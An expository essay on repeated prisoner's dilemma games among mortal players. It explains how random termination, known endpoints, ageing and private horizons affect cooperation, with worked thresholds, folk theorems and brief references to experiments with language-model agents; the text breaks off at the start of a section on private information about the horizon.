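# Random death and cooperation in repeated games among mortal agents

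## What is a repeated game, and what does it mean for a player to be mortal?

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a repeated game is one that the same players play many times, remembering what happened before. Researchers have used repeated games since the 1950s to study how self-interested parties could cooperate when nobody forces them to. If everyone knows which meeting will be the last, reasoning backward from it can prevent cooperation from the start, but cooperation can survive if the end comes at random. People and animals die, and firms fail, often at times nobody fixed in advance, which raises the question of whether random death could serve as a device for making players cooperate.

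### One round and many

Most work on this question uses a single small game, the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither sees the other's choice first. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the book that did much to spread interest in the repeated version, scored the outcomes in points. From one player's side they look like this:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
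|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| **You defect** | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 point and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns more either way, so a player who wants points doesn't need to guess what the other will do. But the other player can reason the same way, and then each gets 1 point when both could have had 3. The argument doesn't depend on these exact numbers, only on T > R > P > S. A further condition, 2R > T + S, ensures that the players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other. Here, taking turns would average 2.5 points a round for each player, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

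Repetition changes the problem because a player can now respond to what the other did last time. A strategy in a repeated game specifies what to do after every possible history of play. One strategy is to always defect. Another is tit for tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Under grim trigger, which is harsher, a player cooperates until the other defects once, then defects forever. Axelrod showed that no strategy is best against every opponent if the future matters enough. The best reply to someone who always defects is to do the same, but the best reply to grim trigger is never to defect, since defecting gains 2 points once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3).

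Game theorists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium in the repeated game, but both players using grim trigger can also be an equilibrium if another round is likely enough.

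Nash equilibrium tests strategies only along the path the players actually follow, so a threat can sustain an equilibrium even if carrying it out would be foolish. Subgame perfection, a stricter standard due to the economist Reinhard Selten, requires the strategies to remain best replies from every point the game could reach, including points that neither player expects. Grim trigger can meet this standard if a player's own defection also triggers permanent defection. Both players then defect forever, and defecting is the best reply to someone who will never cooperate again. Tit for tat generally fails, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) points out. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they copy each other's last move and take turns collecting 5 and 0, an average of 2.5 a round. The injured player could have ignored the accident and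 gone back to 3 a round, so punishing is the worse choice if the game is likely to continue.

### Three things that look like an ending

In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play this kind of game a hundred times in a row. John Nash sent them comments, ten sentences of which survive in a footnote to Flood's report. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash distinguished games with a fixed number of rounds from games of indefinite length, described what is now called grim trigger, and noted that an indefinite game can be treated as having either a fixed chance of ending at each round or payoffs that lose value at a fixed rate.

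That equivalence is convenient, but it has encouraged writers to conflate different things. Axelrod gave two reasons why the next round should count for less than this one. People value later payoffs less, and the players may never meet again because one of them "moves away, changes jobs, dies, or goes bankrupt". He combined both reasons into one number, w. *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (2021) goes further in its wording. It discounts payoffs by a factor λ each round and then calls 1/(1−λ) the expected number of rounds. This is harmless when finding the best reply in a two-player game, but it hides most of what we want to know about death, so it helps to keep three quantities separate.

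Take the end of the whole interaction first. The continuation probability, δ, is the chance that the same interaction goes on to another round. The first round is certain, the second happens with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and the expected number of rounds is the sum

1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + … = 1/(1−δ).

With δ = 0.9 that comes to an average of ten rounds, and two players who cooperate throughout can each expect 30 points. One such game in ten stops after the first round, just over half end by the seventh, and about 35 per cent run past the tenth. The process is also memoryless. Players who reach round fifty can still expect ten rounds, counting the current one, so they never know that the end is near.

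A mortal agent is a player who leaves the game permanently at some round, whether or not the others play on. The survival probability, s, is the chance that a given player lives to the next round, and it differs from the game's continuation probability, δ. If two players die independently and the game stops as soon as either dies, then δ = s². With s = 0.95, each player can expect to live for twenty rounds, but the two can expect to play only about ten together, since δ is roughly 0.9. If the game has ten players and needs all of them, the same s gives a δ of about 0.6 and an expected length of two and a half rounds. A game can also continue after a death, with the survivor playing alone or a newcomer taking the empty place. In that case, s determines how long a player lasts and δ determines how long a particular pairing lasts, so a single discount factor cannot represent both.

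Patience, β, is the weight a player gives to next round's payoff if sure to receive it. A player with β = 0.9 treats 10 points next round as worth 9 now. This weight is multiplied by the chance of continuing, δ, so when both are 0.9 the next round carries a weight of 0.81. The value of steady cooperation then falls from 30 points to just under 16, but the game still lasts ten rounds on average because patience does not affect when it ends. An impatient immortal and a patient mortal may therefore choose the same move for different reasons, and a change in the death rate would affect only the mortal.

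### Death by chance and death by losing

So far, death has not depended on a player's moves, so s is the same for cooperators and defectors. It affects which move is better only by determining how far ahead players should look. Many models that connect mortality with cooperation instead use payoff-linked death, in which whether a player dies depends on how well it has done.

*High Cost of Survival Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* (2025) models mortal players who collect a payoff each round and then pay a survival cost, M. In the simplest version, a player whose payoff is less than M is removed from the game, which could represent starvation or bankruptcy, and the other player has no partner from then on. If M is half a point, using the payoffs above, only the exploited cooperator dies. The defector keeps the 5 points but loses its partner. If M is 2, mutual defectors also die, because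 each earns only 1 point. Players can't choose to leave, unlike in games where a player may walk away from a bad partner to avoid further loss.

In the iterated survival games of *The Consequences of Switching Strategies* (2020), the payoffs are probabilities of surviving the next step. The number of steps is fixed, and a player whose partner has died must face the rest alone.

In models of this sort, the players' own moves determine how long the relationship lasts. Defecting can shorten it, so a selfish player has a reason to keep a partner alive that is separate from punishment and from uncertainty about the last round. The simplest version of the survival-cost model involves no chance, since a player whose payoff falls below M always dies. If cooperation does well there, the cause is the players' dependence on each other, and the result is not evidence that *random* death favours cooperation.

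### Cooperation without kindness

"Cooperate" is the name of a move in these games and implies nothing about motive, though in ordinary speech it often does. Axelrod stipulated that the payoffs already include whatever regard each player has for the other, and added that the players need not be rational or even make conscious choices. The framework applies to bacteria as well as to enemy soldiers in the First World War who avoided shooting to kill as long as the men in the opposite trench did the same.

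If each player valued the other's points exactly as much as their own, cooperating with a cooperator would be worth 6 (3 + 3) and defecting would be worth 5 (5 + 0). Against a defector, cooperating would be worth 5 (0 + 5) and defecting 2 (1 + 1). Cooperation would then be the best choice whatever the other player did, even in a single round. Kindness on that scale removes the dilemma, whereas a random end leaves it in place and, if it works, encourages cooperation by making defection now reduce a player's points later.

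The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Hume's example of two farmers as an early version of the problem. Their corn ripens on different days, and each would gain from the other's help, but both lose their harvests because neither trusts the other to return the favour. Hume's farmer says there is no kindness between them. If they expected to be neighbours for many more harvests, each might help the other even without kindness. The help would probably stop once one of them was about to move away.

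The same distinction applies to the design of AI agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes prompting or fine-tuning language models to act morally as one approach, which helps when the companies and users involved choose to do it. The paper focuses instead on mechanisms that make cooperation the rational choice for agents without changing their aims. Random death would be a mechanism of this kind if designers used it deliberately.

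### The question in three parts

Whether random death makes players cooperate depends first on what it is compared with. One comparison is with a game that has a fixed number of rounds, known to every player. A fair comparison holds other things equal, such as expected length, so a game with δ = 0.9 would be matched with one of exactly ten rounds. Experimenters usually use random stopping to stand in for a game without end, and *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) describes matched games of finite length as the cleanest way to isolate the incentive that comes from continuing. Its language-model agents play 200 guaranteed rounds, after which each further round follows with probability 0.75. The average is 203 rounds, so a matched game with a known end would need to be about that long.

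The other comparison is with a game that has no end, where δ = 1 and players discount the future only because they are impatient. This is a harder test of the idea that death can be used to promote cooperation, because a random end could support more cooperation than a known end but less than no end at all. In that case, uncertainty would undo only part of the damage that an ending causes, and a designer free to choose would do better to leave the players immortal.

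The third part of the question is how much any of this tells us about AI agents. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents in social dilemmas, already tests repetition as a mechanism, alongside reputation, contracts and mediators. But a chance that the game stops is not obviously the same as a chance that a player dies. Liu (2026), in *Time Without Death*, distinguishes an agent's horizon (how far ahead it looks) from irreversibility and from succession, the replacement of one generation by another. For Liu, a death that an outside operator can undo, by restoring a checkpoint or copying the weights elsewhere, lacks what makes human death binding. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) similarly distinguishes an episode, after which the agent and its surroundings start afresh, from a "mortal transition" that no external reset can reverse.

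Definitions of mortality differ. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) calls agents mortal when they are always at risk of entering a state from which they cannot recover. It judges this from the agent's own position, even if someone outside could repair parts of the system. Under this definition, an agent may still be mortal even if an operator has a checkpoint of it saved on disk.

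The typical experiment includes much less than either definition requires. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), the prompt for two language models lists the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and states a 70 per cent chance of at least one more round. Taken at face value, that is a δ of 0.7 and an expected length of about three and a third rounds. This gives the models a horizon, but the prompt mentions only the end of the game, not the death of a player.

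## Why can a random end sustain cooperation?

Suppose two players both use grim trigger, and after each round they play another with probability δ. Cooperation lasts if neither can gain by defecting first. We can check this by comparing a defector's immediate gain with their expected later loss.

### One defection against all the rounds after it

A player who goes on cooperating receives R now and R again in every later round that takes place, so the expected total is

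R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1−δ).

A player who defects now receives T once and P in every later round, since both players then defect forever. The expected total is

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1−δ).

Cooperating is at least as good if R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ). Multiplying both sides by 1−δ turns this into R ≥ (1−δ)T + δP, and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 1/2.

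At δ = 0.4, cooperation is worth 3/0.6 = 5 points and immediate defection is worth 5 + 0.4/0.6, or about 5.7, so grim trigger can't sustain cooperation. At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 points and defection only 14. The defector gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in each later round, so defecting is better only if the players expect less than one further round. The expected number of further rounds is δ/(1−δ), which is two-thirds at δ = 0.4 and nine at δ = 0.9.

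Because the process is memoryless, the comparison is the same in every round, and waiting for a better moment to defect doesn't help.

No strategy can sustain cooperation in every round when δ is below 1/2. Grim trigger's permanent defection is already the worst punishment available, because any player can secure at least P in every round by defecting. Milder punishments need a higher δ. Against tit for tat, a player can defect once, accept 0 points in the next round and then return to 3 points a round. This gains 2 points now and loses 3 in the next round, if there is one, so tit for tat deters defection only if δ is at least 2/3.

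*Repeated Games*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the same four payoffs to two construction firms that bid for city contracts. A firm cooperates by bidding high and defects by undercutting its rival, and δ is the chance that the city offers another contract. Averaged over the contracts, undercutting a rival that uses grim trigger earns 5−4δ, compared with 3 for keeping prices high. That average is 4 when δ is 1/4 but only 2 when δ is 3/4. The firms don't need to know how many contracts are left, only that another is likely enough. (The city, which pays the high prices, would presumably prefer a lower δ.)

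### Why a chance of ending works like impatience

So far the players have valued a point next round as much as a point now. If they are impatient and value a point next round at only β points now, βδ replaces δ in all the sums above, and with our payoffs the condition for steady cooperation becomes βδ ≥ 1/2.

If one event would kill both players, δ is the survival probability s, and the weight on the next round is βs. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, writes the same product as one minus the chance of ending, divided by one plus the rate of time preference.

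Two immortal players with β = 0.6 and two perfectly patient players with s = 0.6 therefore face the same choice. Players in both pairs value steady cooperation at 7.5 points and immediate defection at 6.5. Their best replies are the same, even though one game goes on forever and the other lasts two and a half rounds on average.

A random end is equivalent to impatience for players who maximise their expected payoff, but the equivalence can fail for others. Take a player who cares only about collecting at least 5 points in total. Defecting in the first round guarantees those points. Cooperating brings 3 points in the first round and 3 more if there is a second, so at δ = 0.9 it leaves a 10 per cent risk of falling short. This player therefore defects at any δ below 1. If the game never ended, the same player would lose nothing by cooperating, because the second round would certainly come.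 Impatience makes later points less valuable but not uncertain, so a player who dislikes uncertainty will respond to it differently than to a random end.

The chance of ending need not be constant, but Rasmusen points out that it must stay small enough, a condition that matters more for mortal players. If the chance approaches one over time, "as we might expect of a mortality rate", the argument for cooperation fails even if the chance never reaches one. At some age the players expect so little afterwards that no threat can deter them from defecting. Both can foresee this, so the effect is much like that of a known last round. The standard result therefore fits players who face the same risk at every age, as is roughly true of some accidents, but it describes human old age poorly.

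### Steady cooperation is one equilibrium among many

Cooperation under grim trigger is a special case of the folk theorem, a much wider result that now has many versions. The name comes from the fact that game theorists all knew the result before anyone published it. In *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, Friedman (1971) showed that players who care enough about the future can sustain any outcome that gives every player more than some equilibrium of the single round does. They sustain it by threatening to return to that equilibrium for good, which in the prisoner's dilemma means permanent defection.

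Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) extended the result in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on that player when the player responds as well as possible. If two players are patient enough, every feasible pair of average payoffs above their minimax payoffs can result from a subgame-perfect equilibrium. With three or more players, the proof also assumes that the possible payoffs vary enough for the group to reward those who carry out a punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma, the minimax payoff is 1, the same as the payoff from mutual defection, so the extension adds no new outcomes there.

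Fudenberg and Maskin's construction for two players sustains cooperation with a temporary punishment. After a defection, both players punish each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to what they were doing. If either departs from the punishment, it starts again. With our payoffs and δ = 0.9, two rounds of mutual defection are enough, since the defector gains 2 points and can expect to lose 2 × (0.9 + 0.81), or about 3.4. At δ = 0.6 the punishment has to last three rounds, because the players are less likely to meet again and the expected loss from each round is smaller.

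The theorem also assumes that players can see one another's past moves. A player who can't tell whether the other defected doesn't know when to punish, so the result may fail even with two players. The theorem gives no single value of δ that works for every outcome, because δ has to be higher when a player is more tempted to abandon the outcome.

The players may still not cooperate, because permanent defection by both is an equilibrium at every δ, even 0.999. Raising δ adds other equilibria without removing this one.

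Some of the additional outcomes are unattractive. Take δ = 0.9, and suppose one player always cooperates while the other defects in every even-numbered round. Both know that any departure from this pattern will lead to permanent defection. The first player expects about 15.8 points and the second about 39.5. Each would expect 30 if both always cooperated, but the first player accepts the unequal pattern because defecting immediately would bring only 14.

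Rasmusen proved a stronger version of the point. If the players are patient enough, any sequence of moves over any finite number of rounds could be the opening of some subgame-perfect equilibrium, so whatever an observer saw in the first hundred rounds would be consistent with the theory. Rasmusen concludes that a modeller must justify choosing one equilibrium over the others. The same applies to a model of mortal players. Proving that cooperation is an equilibrium at a certain death rate shows only that deaths at that rate don't make cooperation impossible.

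### Is cooperation worth the risk?

One reason to prefer an equilibrium is that it is safe to aim for. The threshold of 1/2 applies when the partner uses grim trigger, but a player can't be sure that a stranger will. Suppose the partner is equally likely to use grim trigger or to defect forever. At δ = 0.55, the expected totals are as follows.

| | Partner uses grim trigger | Partner always defects | Equal chance of each |
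|---|---|---|---|
| **You use grim trigger** | 6.67 | 1.22 | 3.94 |
| **You always defect** | 6.22 | 2.22 | 4.22 |

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium here, since 6.67 is more than 6.22. But a player who doesn't know which partner to expect does better by defecting.

To find where the balance tips, set the average payoff from grim trigger against the average payoff from always defecting:

½ · R/(1−δ) + ½ · [S + δP/(1−δ)] ≥ ½ · [T + δP/(1−δ)] + ½ · P/(1−δ).

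The term δP/(1−δ) appears on both sides and cancels. Multiplying what remains by 2(1−δ) leaves R + (1−δ)S ≥ (1−δ)T + P, and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (T+P−R−S)/(T−S).

With our payoffs this is 0.6, which means an expected length of 2.5 rounds, compared with 2 at the ordinary threshold.

Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived this stricter value from axioms about how to choose between equilibria. Blonski and Spagnolo (2015), in *Prisoners' other Dilemma*, derived it again by measuring how risky a cooperative equilibrium is compared with the safe one in which everybody defects. The version with equal chances comes from Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, who credit earlier work by Blonski and Spagnolo. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's laboratory experiments, subjects often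 failed to cooperate even where cooperation was an equilibrium.

Unlike the ordinary threshold, the stricter test depends on S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector. The ordinary threshold depends only on the payoffs of a player deciding whether to defect first against grim trigger, and that player never receives S. Only the partner does, in the round of the first defection, since both players cooperate before it and defect after it. If S fell from 0 to −5, the ordinary threshold would stay at 1/2 while the stricter one would rise from 0.6 to 0.8. That seems right, because a player who stands to lose heavily by trusting the wrong person should want a longer future before taking the chance.

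The equal odds are a convention, and a player with better information can redo the calculation. At δ = 0.9, choosing grim trigger over permanent defection gains 16 points if the partner also uses grim trigger and loses 1 point if the partner always defects. Cooperation is then worth trying if the chance of meeting a grim-trigger partner is more than one in seventeen. The required chance rises as the expected game gets shorter, to about 69 per cent at δ = 0.55 and to certainty at exactly 1/2.

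Those odds could change if players can talk before choosing their strategies. Andres (2024) proposes a separate critical value for this case in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*. If talking removed all doubt about the partner, only the ordinary threshold would matter.

The value of 0.6 also has some support that doesn't depend on equal odds. *Cooperation, but no reciprocity* (Breitmoser, 2013) shows that a value above 0.6 guarantees an equilibrium that survives small disturbances to the payoffs and imperfect observation of the other player's moves. Players in that equilibrium cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection, and choose at random if only one cooperated.

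### Taking turns when the future is short

The threshold of 1/2 applies to cooperation in every round. Players who can't sustain that may still do better than permanent defection by taking turns, with one player defecting while the other cooperates in odd rounds, and the roles reversed in even rounds.

The player whose turn it is to cooperate has the stronger reason to quit. Continuing brings S now, T next round, S after that and so on, for a total of (S+δT)/(1−δ²). Quitting brings P in every round, or P/(1−δ). Continuing is at least as good if

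δ ≥ (P−S)/(T−P),

which is 1/4 with our payoffs. At δ = 0.4, where steady cooperation fails, the player who defects first expects about 6 points and the other about 2.4. Under permanent defection each would expect only 1.7. Both gain from taking turns, although they might well quarrel over who goes first.

*On Repeated Games with Complete Information* (Sorin, 1986) shows that even taking turns fails when δ is below min(T−R, P−S)/(T−P), where the only equilibrium payoff is that of permanent defection. T−R is the temptation to defect on a cooperator, and P−S is what a player gives up by cooperating with a defector. Here they are 2 and 1, so when δ is between 1/4 and 1/2, taking turns is possible but steady cooperation is not. Other payoffs can eliminate that range. In Fudenberg and Maskin's example of a prisoner's dilemma, defection in every round is the only equilibrium when δ is below 1/2.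 If a model produces some cooperation at a high death rate, the players may therefore be taking turns, so it is worth checking the sequence of moves as well as how often they cooperate.

### The chance of living does the work

For a perfectly patient player facing grim trigger, steady cooperation is worth 2δ/(1−δ) − 2 points more than immediate defection, where δ is the chance that the game continues after each round. The first term is the reward for keeping the relationship going. It shrinks as the chance of ending rises, so a higher chance of dying never strengthens the reason to cooperate. With a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, cooperation is ahead by 16 points. With a 20 per cent chance it is ahead by 6, and at 50 per cent the advantage is gone.

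Making death more unpleasant wouldn't help either. Rasmusen observes that a lump-sum payment at the end of the game doesn't affect the players' moves, because they don't control when the game ends. (The exception is a payment that changes how much they value other points.) The same reasoning applies to a penalty. If moves don't change the risk of death, players face the same expected loss from it whether they cooperate or defect, so fear of death gives them no reason to prefer either.

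With a random end, no round is certain to be the last, so a surviving player always has some future to lose. This is also true of an endless game. *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) lists conditions for the folk theorem that allow the chance of ending to be zero, or positive but "sufficiently small". Cooperation can survive a small chance of death but doesn't need one. With our payoffs, two immortal players with β = 0.6 can sustain steady cooperation. If each round brings a 20 per cent chance that both die, the weight on the next round falls from 0.6 to 0.48, and they can no longer sustain it.

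## How does a random end compare with a known end and with no end?

Two players who know they will meet exactly ten times can plan backward from the tenth round. Neither can punish the other afterward for defecting in that round, so both defect, as they would in a single game. Since both can foresee this, cooperating in the ninth round cannot lead to cooperation in the tenth, so they defect in the ninth as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each player ends with 10 points instead of the 30 that steady cooperation would have brought. This argument is called backward induction, and an early version appears in Luce and Raiffa's 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*.

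We can also see the unravelling by following each player's best reply. Against grim trigger, the best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 32 points instead of 30. A partner who expects this can earn 30 points instead of 28 by defecting from the ninth round on. Each further step back gains 2 points for the player who takes it, until both defect from the first round. The same happens in a game of a thousand rounds, but it takes more steps.

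Rasmusen points out that in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma with a known end, no Nash equilibrium leads to cooperation in any round, whether or not it is subgame-perfect. If both players predict each other correctly, they both defect in every round.

The argument therefore requires the length of the game and the players' rationality to be common knowledge, meaning that both players know these things, both know that both know them, and so on without limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each player must also keep expecting the other to choose rationally next time, even after seeing the other act irrationally. But after fifty rounds of mutual cooperation, which the theory rules out, a player might have reason to doubt its prediction for round fifty-one. Sobel (1993), in *Backward-Induction Arguments*, replies that the argument works if we read its assumptions as covering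 what players would do and believe in situations that never arise, but adds that the implications for ordinary, imperfect players are limited.

### Known ends that leave room for cooperation

A known last round destroys cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma because mutual defection is the only equilibrium when the game is played once. If a game has several equilibria when played once, the players can choose among them in the last round according to what happened earlier.

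Suppose we add a third move, sabotage. If both players sabotage, each loses 2 points, and if only one does, each loses 3. Mutual sabotage is then an equilibrium, since a player facing sabotage loses less by joining in, and mutual defection is still one too. The players can now agree to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, but to sabotage in the tenth if anyone has defected early. A player who defects in the ninth round gains 2 points in that round but loses 3 in the tenth, by getting −2 instead of 1. The threat is credible because sabotage is a best reply to sabotage.

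Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved a folk theorem for games with a known end. If the game is long enough, the players' average payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium can come close to any feasible payoffs above their minimax levels. The main condition is that each player gets different payoffs in at least two equilibria of the game played once. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma does not meet this condition because it has only one equilibrium.

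In *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, Benoît and Krishna (1998) later treated every repeated game as a stretch of ordinary rounds followed by an "end-game". Cooperation in the earlier rounds is possible if the end-game allows severe enough punishment. One of their examples is the gold watch that some companies give long-serving employees at retirement. With our payoffs, a final payment of slightly more than 2 points, made only if both players have cooperated throughout, would remove the temptation to defect in the last round. The payment need not be larger in a game of a thousand rounds than in a game of ten. Rasmusen found that a lump sum had no effect, but in his case the players received it whatever they had done.

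Doubt about the other player can have a similar effect. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982), both players know the exact number of rounds, but Column thinks there is a small chance ε that Row can only play tit for tat. If Row defects after Column has cooperated, Column learns that Row isn't limited to tit for tat, and both defect from then on. While many rounds remain, a rational Row does better by imitating tit for tat, and Column, expecting this, does better by cooperating.

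The number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on the payoffs and ε but not on the length of the game. With our payoffs, and setting aside equilibria that are worse for one player and no better for the other, neither player defects while more than 3 + 6/ε rounds remain. At ε = 1 per cent, that is 603 rounds, so in a game of 1,000 rounds they cooperate for at least the first 397. They probably cooperate for longer, since Kreps and colleagues describe their bounds as loose.

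Only some kinds of doubt allow cooperation. The players can cooperate even if Column knows that Row isn't restricted to tit for tat, as long as Row isn't sure that Column knows. But if Column only suspects that Row enjoys returning cooperation, and Row has no such doubt about Column, both defect throughout. If each suspects this of the other, cooperation becomes possible, though mutual defection is also an equilibrium. Benoît and Krishna showed that irrationality confined to the end of the game is enough for a folk theorem, and suggested calling such irrationality "senility". In all these cases the players know when the game will end, so cooperation in a game with a known end doesn't by itself show that they are unsure about its length.

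### A random end with a limit

A random end alone isn't enough to prevent unravelling. Suppose a game is equally likely to last any number of rounds from one to ten. The chance of another round is 9/10 after the first, 2/3 after the eighth and 1/2 after the ninth. No player knows in advance which round will be the last, but they all know the game can't go past the tenth.

If the players reach round ten, the last possible round, they defect. Cooperating in round nine can't change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies back to round one. The game lasts five and a half rounds on average. A game with a constant continuation probability δ of about 0.82 has the same average length, but grim trigger easily sustains cooperation in it.

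Rasmusen also distinguishes a game that will end at some uncertain date before a fixed time from one with a constant chance of ending each round. The longest possible future shrinks as the first game goes on, but in the second the expected number of remaining rounds stays the same however long play has lasted.

Even a very distant limit on the number of rounds rules out cooperation. If δ = 0.9 and any game that reaches round 1,000 stops there, the chance of getting that far is less than one in 10⁴⁵, but backward induction still leads to defection in the first round. Because this result depends on an event that will almost certainly never happen, it is hard to take as a prediction about real players.

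One way to relax it is to assume that players ignore very small gains, an idea that Benoît and Krishna trace to Radner in 1980. Planning at the start to defect in round 1,000 adds 2 points only if the game reaches that round, which has a chance of less than one in 10⁴⁵. If players ignore gains that small, both can plan to cooperate throughout. But a player who reaches round 1,000 would give up 2 of a possible 5 points by cooperating, which is not a small loss. Whether a distant limit matters therefore depends on whether players keep to plans that were nearly best when they made them or reconsider when the limit is close.

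### Do mortal players know such a limit?

Nobody lives for a thousand years, so every human relationship may seem to have a limit that everyone knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this argument to Kavka in 1983 and illustrates it with a shopkeeper, Jones, and a customer, Smith. Jones can't make more than one sale a second and won't live for a thousand years, so the two can't do business more than 10¹² times. If both know this, and each knows that the other knows it, backward induction can start from that limit.

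In *Indefinite terminating points and the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Carroll (1987) formalized the argument and concluded that a prisoner's dilemma of finite but indefinite length has no cooperative equilibrium. Carroll therefore questioned how much the cooperative equilibria of infinite games, such as Axelrod's, can explain.

Becker and Cudd (1990), in *Indefinitely repeated games*, replied that the conclusion depends on how Carroll modelled the game. A game with a limit on the number of rounds reduces to a finite one, so its players defect by backward induction. Becker and Cudd proposed a model in which the game continues after each round with some probability and need not have such a limit.

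Carroll's reasoning is sound if the players share a limit, even one that is far too high. But Smith and Jones must both regard any later sale as impossible, not just very unlikely, and be certain that the other does too. The encyclopedia adds another difficulty. In the standard model, the players know from the outset the chance of continuing after every round, so if that chance ever reaches zero, they also know the first round after which it does. Smith and Jones would therefore have to know the date of their last possible sale, but the argument seemed plausible because it required only a rough overestimate.

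Economists disagree about which model to use for a similar reason. Rubinstein argued in 1991 that people generally treat even a short game of known length as endless, so an infinite game is the best model of it. Benoît and Krishna found it odd to suppose that otherwise rational players see twenty rounds as infinitely many. They also objected that the infinite model gives little reason to expect the change in behaviour that experimenters usually see near the end. A game may also outlast its players, since newcomers can replace those who die.

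### Growing old

Rasmusen's warning about rising mortality also follows from backward induction. Becker and Cudd pointed out that players can reason backward without a limit if the chance of continuing becomes low and stays low. With our payoffs, low means below 1/4, where even taking turns fails.

Suppose a pair's chance of continuing is 95 per cent after the first round and then falls by 1 per cent of its value each round. It never reaches zero, but it is below 1/4 from round 134 on. Players who got that far would defect, so they defect in round 133 and in every round before it, even though their chance of reaching round 134 is less than one in 10⁴¹. As with the distant limit, the argument is valid but demanding, because both players must know the whole schedule of risks and agree on the exact round after which the future is too short to sustain cooperation.

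Arribas and Urbano (2000), in *Repeated Games with Probabilistic Horizon*, let the players share any probability distribution over the length of the game, and find that cooperation is possible if the distribution meets certain conditions. Cooperation therefore depends on more than the average length. For instance, if the length follows a Poisson distribution, it has no upper limit, but the chance of continuing falls towards zero, so players of the prisoner's dilemma defect from the start.

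A rising death rate need not rule out cooperation if it levels off. Benoît and Krishna consider a chance of continuing that starts near 1 and falls towards 1/2. In their example, players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, and a player who cooperates with a defector loses 3. If a player who defects on a cooperator gets 5, the players can only defect. If that player gets 4, they can cooperate, provided the chance of continuing falls slowly enough. The death rates are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them alone whether ageing will prevent cooperation.

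If the chance of continuing falls to zero, whether players can cooperate depends on the choices open to them. A game with finitely many moves and only one equilibrium, such as the prisoner's dilemma, allows no cooperation. If each player has two different equilibrium payoffs, as in the sabotage example, a folk theorem holds for long games. Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995), in *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, studied games in which players can choose how much to cooperate.

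Suppose each of two players can give the other any benefit x by giving up x². In a single game, neither would help. With a constant chance δ of another round, helping each other by x in every round is worth (x − x²)/(1 − δ) to each player, while accepting help once without returning it is worth x. Grim trigger therefore sustains any x up to δ. Even a 1 per cent chance of another round supports help of 0.01, because as x shrinks, the x² a player saves by not helping falls much faster than the benefit x of being helped.

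Now let δₜ, the chance of continuing after round t, fall towards zero. When the amounts are small and only the next round matters much, the players will keep helping if

xₜ² ≤ δₜ xₜ₊₁.

Taking logarithms and applying this repeatedly gives

ln x₁ ≤ ½ ln δ₁ + ¼ ln δ₂ + ⅛ ln δ₃ + …

The players can give some help in the first round if the sum on the right is finite, but none if it falls to minus infinity. This is a rough version of Bernheim and Dasgupta's condition, which also requires smooth payoffs and a single-round equilibrium that leaves room for both players to gain. The condition is mild enough to be met by a chance of continuing that starts at 1/10 and falls to a tenth of its previous value each round. In that case, though, the players can help by only about 0.01 in the first round, while 0.5 would be best for both. A chance that is squared each round, going from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/16,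 does not meet the condition.

These results assume that the risk only rises and that the players foresee it. Barlo and Urgun (2011) let the weight players put on the future vary at random, sometimes coming arbitrarily close to zero. Long runs of defection are then certain to occur eventually, but a folk theorem still holds if the weight starts high enough. So, at least in the prisoner's dilemma, occasional bad years don't rule out cooperation the way a steady decline does.

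### Knowing your own end but not your partner's

So far the players have had the same information about the end. But people often know more about their own future than others do, as when an employee has privately accepted another job or a patient has received a diagnosis. Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, models two players who each learn at the start which round will be their last. The game stops when either leaves, so each player knows a different limit on how long it can last.

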